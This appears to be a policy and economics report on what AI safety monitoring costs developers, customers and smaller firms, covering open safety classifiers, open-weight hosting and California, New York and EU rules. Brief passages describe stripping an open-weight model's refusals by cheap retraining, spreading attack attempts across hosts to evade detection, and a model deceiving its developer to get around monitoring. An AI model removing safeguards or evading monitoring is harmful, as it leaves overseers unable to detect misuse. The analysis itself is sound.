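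A developer can still profit from a model it doesn't sell. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report described heavy internal use of an unreleased model for coding, other agent work and producing data. Anthropic told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions and that it never meant to release it, so the case doesn't show that the company gave up sales for safety. It does show that internal use can offset some of the sales a developer loses by withholding a model. A company might also sell products built with the model while keeping the model itself internal. This would reduce the risk of misuse by customers but could leave employees exposed to the model's own misbehaviour, and it would give the company an advantage over rivals without an equally strong model.

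The employees' fears don't prove that either company has chosen profit over safety, and both had evidently held back some models up to that point. But the internal debate suggests that withholding a model is a harder commercial test of a safety policy than daily monitoring, because a company can pay for monitoring and still sell the model.

### What customers have shown they will pay for

Public evidence on whether customers will pay for safety is mostly indirect, and some of it comes from companies with something to sell. Anthropic uses safety as a selling point for its shares, telling investors on the cover of its stock market filing that its governance reflects its commitment to safety and that its public purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". This shows how the company wants to present itself, but it isn't evidence that business customers choose Claude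 because it is safer.

Anthropic's early focus on enterprise customers is a simpler explanation for its success with businesses. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed its lead over OpenAI largely to that focus. A company that starts selling to banks and insurers early can develop the products and hire the sales staff to serve them, whatever it spends on monitoring. Thompson's alternative explanation is that Anthropic feels justified in pursuing its business aggressively because it believes in its own commitment to safety. In that case, the commitment could help the company even if customers paid nothing extra for it.

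The filing also gives reasons to doubt that safety always wins business. In February, Anthropic refused to agree that the US government could use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours of the Defense Department's response, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors the continuing dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

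This dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, not about monitoring, but it closely matches the two-developer example because one company refused and the other took the business. It also makes the spring sales figures harder to interpret. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and resisted the Pentagon in the same month, so a customer who cared about principles could have thought better or worse of it.

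Anthropic released models on September 1 that addressed customers' complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In these complaints, customers did not ask for weaker protection against weapons, but they wanted fewer of the drawbacks that came with it.

Businesses that pay for Amazon's content filters evidently value them. But the filters mostly protect the buyer, and their price doesn't show how many businesses buy them or whether those businesses would also pay to protect strangers.

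A choice experiment could measure this more directly. Researchers would offer purchasing managers pairs of AI services that differ in price, quality and independently tested safety. If half of the managers chose a well-monitored service at 3.5 cents a request over an otherwise identical one at 3.2 cents, the typical manager would value the monitoring at about 0.3 cents a request. People tend to overstate what they would pay when the choice is hypothetical, so contracts and competitive tenders would be better evidence. Researchers would also need to ask separately about safeguards that protect the buyer and those that protect other people.

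The premium that customers must be willing to pay for monitoring may be small. In the earlier example with three developers, the one that monitored alone at a 20 percent overhead would lose nothing if customers valued the monitoring at its cost of 0.32 cents a request, or 10 percent of the price. With the 0.8 percent overhead estimated for Anthropic's newest chat classifiers, the premium falls to 0.4 percent of the price. False alarms would raise it to about 2 percent if monitoring wrongly blocked 0.05 percent of requests and each lost answer was worth $1.

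Monitoring an agent costs more, but it also protects the customer more directly. In the earlier agent example, monitoring adds 45 cents to the cost of each task. If an unmonitored agent causes one serious accident in every 1,000 tasks and monitoring prevents it, monitoring saves the customer money as long as the accident would cost more than $450. If wrongful stops cost the customer another 45 cents per task, the accident would have to cost more than $900. An insurer whose agent handles medical records could easily lose more than that from a single leak.

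## What can smaller developers afford?

A small company can sell a model as dangerous as a large company's, but it has less revenue to pay for safeguards. How much monitoring it has to do depends on whether it trains its own models, hosts open-weight models that other companies trained, or builds applications on a large laboratory's API.

### What each business has to do itself

| Business | What it inherits | What it has to do itself |
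|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | Only published research and free tools | All checks, red-teaming, investigation and policy work |
| Hosts open-weight models | The refusals trained into each model | All monitoring of prompts, answers and customers |
| Builds applications on an API | The laboratory's classifiers and investigators | Rules for its own product, tracing its users, handling false alarms |

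A company that trains its own model, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada, has to build its own safeguards or borrow them. It has access to the model's activations, so it can use a probe, which takes little compute, as its first check. A host has this access too, but each probe works on only one model, so a host that offers 30 models would have to train 30 probes.

The only safeguard a host gets with the download is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which anyone with the parameters can undo with further training. The developer's classifiers, investigators and records of suspicious accounts stay with its own service.

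Developers who build applications on another company's model have the least monitoring to do. If a start-up sells claims software that runs on Claude, Anthropic's classifiers already check requests for weapons-related content, and the start-up pays for this through the token price. The start-up still needs its own rules, for instance to stop its assistant from giving medical advice. It also has to be able to trace misuse to individual users, since one person's misuse could get the whole account suspended. A small team can probably do both with a few weeks of programming and a free moderation tool.

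### One safety programme at four revenues

Suppose a full safety programme costs $20 million a year however many requests arrive, and checking the requests costs another 2.5 percent of revenue. (A 5 percent overhead on serving costs comes to that when serving takes half of revenue.) The total is:

share of revenue = fixed programme / revenue + 2.5%

| Annual revenue | Fixed programme | Checks on requests | Total |
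|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| $500 million | 4% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| $100 million | 20% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

These figures are illustrative. If serving customers takes half of revenue, the largest developer has $47.40 of every $100 left for research, sales and profit after paying for safeguards, and the smallest has $27.50. The smallest can't charge more for the same safeguards, so the difference slows its growth or comes out of its investors' money.

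In practice, a developer with $100 million in sales would run a smaller programme. If the programme cost $2 million a year, the developer's total would fall to 4.5 percent of revenue. But at the salaries assumed earlier, keeping one investigator on duty around the clock would use $1.25 million of the $2 million, leaving $750,000 for red-teaming, classifiers and policy. That may be enough for a model much less capable than the leading ones, but it would be very little for one that can write working cyberattacks, because attackers choose models for their capabilities, regardless of the developer's revenue.

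There is little public data on safety staffing at smaller developers. The Chinese developer MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, and nearly 74 percent of them worked in research and development, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). That left about 100 people for all other work. A team of five safety investigators would have been about 5 percent of that group, though some of the researchers may also have worked on safety.

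Cohere has appointed its first chief information security officer, Jaya Baloo. Her job is to protect the company's systems rather than monitor its customers, but the appointment suggests that even a well-funded company can be late to create such posts. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reported in October that Cohere was seeking C$7 billion from investors at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. If it raises that much, a US$20 million safety programme would use less than half a percent of the money each year. A smaller developer may therefore be able to afford more than its revenue suggests.

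Mistral received the lowest score of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with 0.33 points, an F. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. The reviewers relied largely on published policies and disclosures, and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Its score may therefore reflect limited disclosure as well as weak safety practices. Money doesn't fully explain the scores either, since the Chinese start-up Z.ai scored 0.88, just above the far larger Alibaba's 0.87 and well above xAI's 0.65.

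### OpenAI's free safety models

A smaller developer can avoid part of the fixed cost by using somebody else's classifier. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models are free to download, modify and use commercially. Like the related Safety Reasoner that OpenAI uses internally, they reason from a written policy. OpenAI recommends this approach for developers who don't have enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk.

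OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with Safety Reasoner and a much larger general model:

| Model | Correct on every policy at once | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
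| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The first test applies several policies to each text and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets all of them right. With five policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 86 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. ToxicChat consists of real users' questions to a chatbot.

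The smaller model did almost as well as the larger one, so a developer loses little by choosing it. Both came within two points of Safety Reasoner on ToxicChat, but Safety Reasoner was noticeably better than either at applying several policies at once.

OpenAI acknowledges that these models can be too slow and expensive to run on everything, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat them. The models also received no extra training data on biology or cybersecurity, so a developer worried about weapons has to write a policy that explains which virology questions are dangerous. Few small companies employ anyone who could do that. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* points out that OpenAI didn't publish the policies and examples behind its own systems.

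### What a check costs next to the answer

OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, lists the smaller model on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. Users there sent it about 308 million tokens a day and got about 43 million back. At list prices, all of that checking cost about $36 a day. The figure excludes companies that run their own copies.

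To check the insurer's claim file and summary against a 1,000-token policy, the model would read 5,000 tokens. At the same ratio, it would write about 700 tokens, and the check would cost 0.06 cents. The table compares this with the price of writing the 1,000-token summary. Prices for the first three Chinese models come from Fortune (2026), and the price for DeepSeek V4 Flash comes from *China's cheap AI flood*, by the consultancy Sinolytics.

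| Model writing the summary | Price per million output tokens | Price of the summary | Check as a share of that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 4 cents | 1.5% |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 1.5 cents | 4% |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 0.44 cents | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.87 | 0.087 cents | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.28 | 0.028 cents | 210% |

Customers pay for the prompt as well as the response, so the check adds a smaller percentage to the whole bill than to the price of the response alone. With Google's Gemma 4 31B at AWS's prices, the entire request costs 0.08 cents, and the check would add about 72 percent.

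### Smaller and faster classifiers

Models that answer with a single word avoid the cost of generating written reasoning. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes one that Mistral released in August 2026, a free 3-billion-parameter classifier that runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The developer asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and gets back the probability of "yes". If such a card rents for 40 cents an hour, running it all year costs about $3,500.

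Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* reports that Shieldstral scored 84.1 on ToxicChat, against 79.8 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. But on the prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual test, it scored 70.3, against 83.9 for the other model. Mistral warns that Shieldstral can be less reliable on coded or disguised text and very long documents. Mistral trained it on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, so a developer would have to split up the 200,000-token record of an agent's work in the earlier example to check it, and might miss a harmful plan that is clear only from the whole record.

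Mistral built the classifier partly for itself, to check the inputs and outputs of the language models in its Vibe product. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that cost often determines whether a company checks every request or only a sample. A company that checks one request in 20 cuts its bill by 95 percent but misses about 95 percent of one-off harmful requests.

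Developers have several alternatives to Shieldstral. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes close to it on many of Mistral's tests, while Meta's older Llama Guard 4 scored only 51.0 on ToxicChat. Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B accepts long policies and is cheap to run because it uses only about 4 billion of its 25 billion parameters on each token. ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes open-source safety tools, warns that the field lacks reliable benchmarks for comparing such models. Comparison is harder when customers write their own policies, because a model can score well if its built-in standards happen to match the test's, yet fail to apply a customer's rule that differs from those standards.

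### Free software still needs staff

Suppose a small service handles 10,000 exchanges a day and checks each one with gpt-oss-safeguard at 0.06 cents per check. The checks cost about $6 a day. If the model wrongly flags 1 percent of exchanges and a person spends ten minutes on each flag, false alarms take up nearly 17 hours of staff time a day. At $60 an hour, that costs $1,000 a day.

The service could reduce this by running Shieldstral on everything and sending only the 100 flagged exchanges to gpt-oss-safeguard, which would cost 6 cents in total for the second check. A few organisations already use both kinds of model, according to Ponak. If the second check clears nine out of ten, staff can review the remaining flags in less than two hours a day, at a cost of about $100. That is manageable, but it is still much more than the computing cost, and someone has to be available when a serious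 flag arrives at night.

ROOST supplies software for the people who do this work. It started in 2025 with $28 million, and its founders included Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. Its review tool, Coop, queues flagged material, shows reviewers the context and records their decisions, but developers still have to provide the reviewers. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* announcement says that one adopter, with tens of millions of users, estimated it had cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95 percent. If such tools cost $1 million of the $20 million programme, the same saving would lower the smallest developer's overhead from 22.5 percent of revenue to about 21.5 percent.

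Osprey, ROOST's other main tool, looks for patterns across events, such as many new accounts behaving alike. Discord originally built it. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports that Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day at services such as the social network Bluesky, so a small developer is unlikely to outgrow it. But analysts have to write the rules. ROOST says in its roadmap that organisations rarely define policies for correlated accounts or sequences of behaviour, although it expects AI-assisted abuse to take those forms.

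ROOST also distributes "policy packs", including rules on teenagers' safety from OpenAI and on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. These save small companies some policy writing, and partly make up for OpenAI's decision not to publish the policies it uses internally. However, most of ROOST's work has concerned social platforms and child safety, which require different knowledge from weapons or misbehaving agents. By May 2026 ROOST had not hired full-time engineers for its development team, and it doesn't build new classifiers. A company that relies on its tools still needs an engineer who can install and fix them.

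### Who gets the threat information

Some classifiers depend on information that a small company can't easily obtain. Anthropic developed one to detect conversations about building nuclear weapons with the help of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the country's nuclear arsenal. Agency staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy or medicine. Anthropic could use the list without exposing classified information.

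In a test on hundreds of artificial conversations, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the conversations were harmful. If there were 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent could still label all 80 correctly. That rate would be far too high for a service where almost every customer is honest.

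In real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were discussing current events during a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Anthropic cleared them with a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together. A developer that copied only the classifier would have had to review those cases by hand.

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. It hopes the partnership can be a model for "any AI developer", but elsewhere says the resources are for "other leading AI companies". A small host may therefore get less from the offer than OpenAI or Google would. Publishing the list of warning signs could also help attackers avoid detection. The agency could instead run a checking service that returns only a score, but small developers would then have to send it their customers' text.

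Smaller developers also see less of each attack. If someone sends 500 versions of a forbidden question to one large laboratory, that laboratory has all 500 on record. If the attacker instead splits the versions evenly among 20 hosts of the same open-weight model, each host sees only 25. Osprey can find patterns within one company's records, but to connect the 20 accounts, the hosts would have to share customer information, which raises privacy and competition law problems.

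### Who monitors an open-weight model

A developer that releases a model's parameters does not pay to monitor people who use the model outside the developer's own service. Whoever runs the model becomes responsible for monitoring and may decide not to pay for it.

American companies are taking over more of this responsibility from Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of the trend in November. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In July, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Neither figure covers the whole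 market, since many businesses buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has described its use of Chinese models as "limited". One of the customised models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. If these were as long as the insurer's request, checking all of them with gpt-oss-safeguard would cost about $47 a day, or $17,000 a year. A company of Airbnb's size can easily afford that. It also has good reasons to stop its assistant from insulting a guest or revealing an address, and few people would use a holiday-rental assistant to plan an attack.

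Buyers may not know which company is responsible for a product's safeguards. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, customers would not have known to ask which safeguards came from Moonshot and which from Anysphere. The committees proposed an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product.

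The larger danger comes from people who run a model because nobody is monitoring its use. The committees' report cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Retraining that cost an estimated $4,400 cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, according to Bot Mutiny. An attacker would still need machines powerful enough to run the model. Hosts could make such machines harder to get by screening their customers, but they couldn't stop an attacker who owned some.

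### Why Chinese models are cheap

The lack of monitoring explains only a small part of the price difference between Chinese and American models. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens and DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs $0.87, a gap of $19.13. If Anthropic's gross margin is 44 percent, serving a million output tokens costs it $11.20, including monitoring. The table shows, for three of the overheads discussed earlier, how much the gap would shrink if Anthropic stopped monitoring and passed all the savings on to customers.

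| Monitoring overhead on serving cost | Monitoring cost per million output tokens | Share of the price gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $0.09 | 0.5% |
| 5% | $0.53 | 3% |
| 20% | $1.87 | 10% |

Anthropic's margin accounts for $8.80 of its price, much more than monitoring does at any of these overheads. The rest of the difference must come mainly from running costs, subsidies and how much customers will pay for better answers. Even the 10 percent holds only if DeepSeek does no monitoring on its own service, and we can't tell from its price whether that is true.

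The House committees' chairmen point to other savings. They write that leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and receive subsidised computing and support from state investment funds and state-owned shareholders. They also cite federal findings that these developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy some of the models' abilities, which would have cut their development costs. The low prices may not last, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

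A business that downloads a model doesn't pay the developer's prices. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer, so they spent money on computing and engineers but contributed nothing to the cost of training the models. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one would take up to six months.

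Customers may prefer models without outside monitoring for reasons other than price. A bank that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to let a supplier store its data for 30 days, and no supplier's classifier can interrupt its agents. The committees found that customisation and near-frontier performance also drove adoption. None of the three companies they examined is reported to have chosen a Chinese model to avoid safeguards. However, Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes the security expert Mark Montgomery predicting that companies will ignore safety "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

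A host could add monitoring to a cheap model and still charge far less than Anthropic. With the 0.06-cent check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's summary would cost about 0.15 cents, compared with 2 cents for the same amount of output from Opus 5.5. But the host competes mainly with other companies running the same model. A customer who moved to a host without the check would get identical answers for about 40 percent less.

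## Do safety laws help or hurt smaller developers?

A host that adds a safety check to an open-weight model risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A law requiring both to add the check would help the careful host, but if it also required each to employ a compliance team, a smaller host might have to close. Economists have developed both arguments, and which one applies to AI depends mostly on what a law requires and whom it covers.

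### The case for a common minimum

In the earlier example of three identical developers, a law that required all three to monitor would raise the careful developer's profit from 72 to 90 and remove its rivals' advantage. Size makes no difference here, because monitoring adds the same amount to the cost of every request.

In Uri Ronnen's model in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), two companies choose the quality of their products, which customers can see, and then set prices. Without a minimum quality standard, one company chooses high quality and the other low, partly because they compete less on price when their products differ.

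Suppose the two products score 10 and 2 for quality, and customers value each point at anything from nothing to $1. The companies then charge $4.21 and $0.42. If a standard raises the weaker product's score to 4, the products become more alike, and prices change to $3.33 and $0.67. The better company's revenue falls by 16 percent, while its rival's revenue rises by 67 percent before subtracting the cost of the improvement. The share of potential customers who buy either product rises from 79 to 83 percent. In Ronnen's full model, the better company also improves its product, but not by enough to restore the original quality gap, and a well-chosen standard leaves customers better off.

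A minimum standard could therefore hurt a developer that sells safety as a feature. This could happen with agent monitoring, which protects the customer's own files. Customers care much less about weapons screening, so the three-developer example, in which the careful developer gains, fits that case better.

### The case that rules protect incumbents

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a cost it has to pay itself, if the cost hurts its rivals so much that the market price rises by more than the company's own cost per unit does.

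Suppose a large developer has good probes and can comply with a monitoring rule for 0.05 cents per request, while each of its two rivals has to run a separate model, which costs 0.64 cents per request. Under the same three-developer formula, the price rises by 0.33 cents, the large developer's profit rises by 38 percent, and each rival's profit falls by 35 percent.

A fixed cost can have a similar effect by driving a company out. Suppose three developers each earn 100 from their customers, but one has 90 in other fixed costs and keeps 10. If a rule costs each developer 15, that one leaves. The other two then earn 178 each and keep 163 after paying for compliance, so they have a good reason to support the rule even if it doesn't improve safety.

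### Fixed costs, thresholds and outside auditors

A safety law is easier on small developers if the cost of complying grows with their traffic. Requiring every developer to run the whole $20 million safety programme from the earlier example would mainly hurt small firms.

Lawmakers can spare smaller developers the cost of a safety law by exempting companies below a certain size, but a growing company then faces that cost suddenly when it crosses the line. If crossing it costs $2 million a year, a developer with a 44 percent gross margin needs about $4.5 million of extra sales to make up for it. Few companies with $500 million in revenue would stop growing to avoid that. If it costs $20 million a year, the developer needs about $45 million of extra sales, and it might delay growth or restructure to stay exempt.

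Exempting small companies also gives up some of the benefit of a common minimum standard. A careful small host still has to compete with careless ones, and an exempt company may have a dangerous model.

Small developers can also manage a fixed cost better if they can hire a specialist to do the work. A firm that audits 20 developers can spread the cost of its experts over all of them. California is setting up such a market. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), one law signed in September sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Another requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered people can't carry out the audits that law covers. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would have separate standards while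 national and international ones were still developing.

If few auditors register, they can charge high prices, and small developers may be worse off than if they were free to hire anyone. Auditors can check whether a company has a sound procedure for handling alerts, but the company still needs someone to respond to alerts at night.

### Who the three main laws cover

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union began enforcing its duties for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. All three cover developers based on how much computing power was used to train their models.

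| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duties apply to | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Providers of general-purpose models; 10^23 operations is a rough guide |
| Heavier duties apply to | Those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Relief for small firms | No safety framework or fines below the revenue line | Lighter duties below the revenue line | No revenue line; simpler ways to comply |
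| Continuous monitoring of traffic | Not required | Not required | Not prescribed, but the heavier duties include continuing risk management |

The computing thresholds are easier to understand as sums of money. If a chip performs 10^15 operations per second, runs at 40 percent of its capacity and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Reaching the EU's threshold for systemic risk costs about $14 million on the same assumptions. Neither American law covers a company that only hosts other people's models or builds applications on an API, so neither helps a careful host that loses customers to a careless one.

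### Reports rather than monitoring in California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" among its aims. A frontier developer below the law's revenue threshold must publish a short report with each new model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and release date. The report can be part of the technical document that developers usually publish. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

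SB 53 also requires a developer above the threshold to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents, but the company decides how much monitoring that involves. A company that promises to run classifiers on all traffic has to do so, but a rival can promise less, so the law doesn't set a common minimum for monitoring.

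The reporting rule may even reward a developer for looking less closely, because the deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident. The company then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. A careless company could easily overlook one type of incident on the list, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Most incidents on the list involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and would be hard to miss.

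The *California SB 53* entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Only large frontier developers can face this penalty, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue, much less than the cost of a full safety programme.

California lawmakers reduced the bill's requirements before passing it. According to an early State Assembly analysis, a revenue threshold of $100 million would avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. Lawmakers then raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a later Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

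The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's two groups of developers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version covered models above 10^26 operations whose computing cost more than $100 million. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes duties to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report incidents, the most significant of which apply only to large developers. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's financial regulator has broad powers to make further rules, so the burden could grow.

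Politics could also change both states' rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, which revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). By contrast, a federal executive order of December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

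### Wider coverage in Europe

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many more developers because it has no revenue threshold. The provider of any general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Developers that release open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

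Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models, and track and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, adds monitoring after release. This is closer to a duty to monitor continuously than anything in the American laws, but it doesn't require a classifier on every request. The code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways, and Mistral and Cohere have signed it.

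The maximum fine is larger relative to turnover for small firms. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the maximum is therefore 15 percent. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small company would probably pay much less, but its lawyers still have to plan for the maximum.

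*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies for information by September 1. For a small developer, answering such a request may take more work than the documentation.

### What complying costs

The most detailed official estimate concerns a different part of the EU law. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 if the system was worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. Consultants produced the estimate by listing the tasks a company would have to carry out, estimating the hours for each and multiplying them by a standard labour cost.

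Their supporting study also estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The lower set-up figure is 19 percent of annual sales for a company with sales of €1 million, and 0.02 percent for one with sales of €1 billion. The estimates don't cover the duties for general-purpose models, because lawmakers added those later.

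SB 53 probably costs the leading laboratories little. The legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so much of the extra work falls on a company that later crosses the $500 million revenue threshold and has to write its first one. This gives the incumbents a small advantage of the kind Salop and Scheffman described. But the cost of writing and maintaining a framework is unlikely to decide whether a company that large survives.

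### Lessons from Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing in May 2018, offers better evidence of what happens when a law covers small companies too. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent after enforcement began, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative to smaller suppliers. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

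The effect on new products seems to have lasted longer. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and the rate of new releases halved. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies across many countries and estimated that the law cut profits by 8 percent on average at companies exposed to it. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much, while large ones were hardly affected.

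SB 53 and the RAISE Act are unlikely to have effects on this scale. GDPR covers almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, including very small ones, and it restricted the use of data that many apps depended on. The American AI laws exempt most small developers and mainly require documents. The studies measured companies' losses but not people's gains in privacy, and users may have been better off without some of the apps that disappeared.

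The European AI duties are a closer match because they apply to small developers. The study of websites also suggests that a legal exemption can't stop customers from favoring large suppliers. The websites chose which suppliers to drop, and they tended to keep the large ones. A bank that buys AI could similarly ask every supplier for a published safety framework and an outside audit, whether or not the law requires them. A small developer would then have to pay for them anyway or lose the sale.

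### Do the leading labs want rules that protect them?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow development deliberately. According to Mills, he asked the government either to mediate or to grant a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety conversations. The next day, in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, the company's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the request "a cartel by any other name".

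Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing the rules while also deciding how fast the technology moves. His main example is the credit-rating industry. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms as recognised raters without publishing criteria for others to join them. The three firms earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. They were still the only recognised raters 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis. Gomez also cites European carmakers, which obtained an exemption from competition rules in 1985 by arguing that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers should control who sold and repaired them.

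*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Former OpenAI executive Zack Kass said the large companies want "cartel-like policy" (*AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, Information Age, 2026). Mills reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body, and that critics fear it could shut out smaller competitors and open-source developers.

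The rating-agency example became more relevant in October, when the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and examine the laboratories' models. The laboratories could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition wouldn't stop an evaluator from being lenient to keep a client. Whether the evaluators also became a closed group, as the rating firms did, would depend on how easy it was to register.

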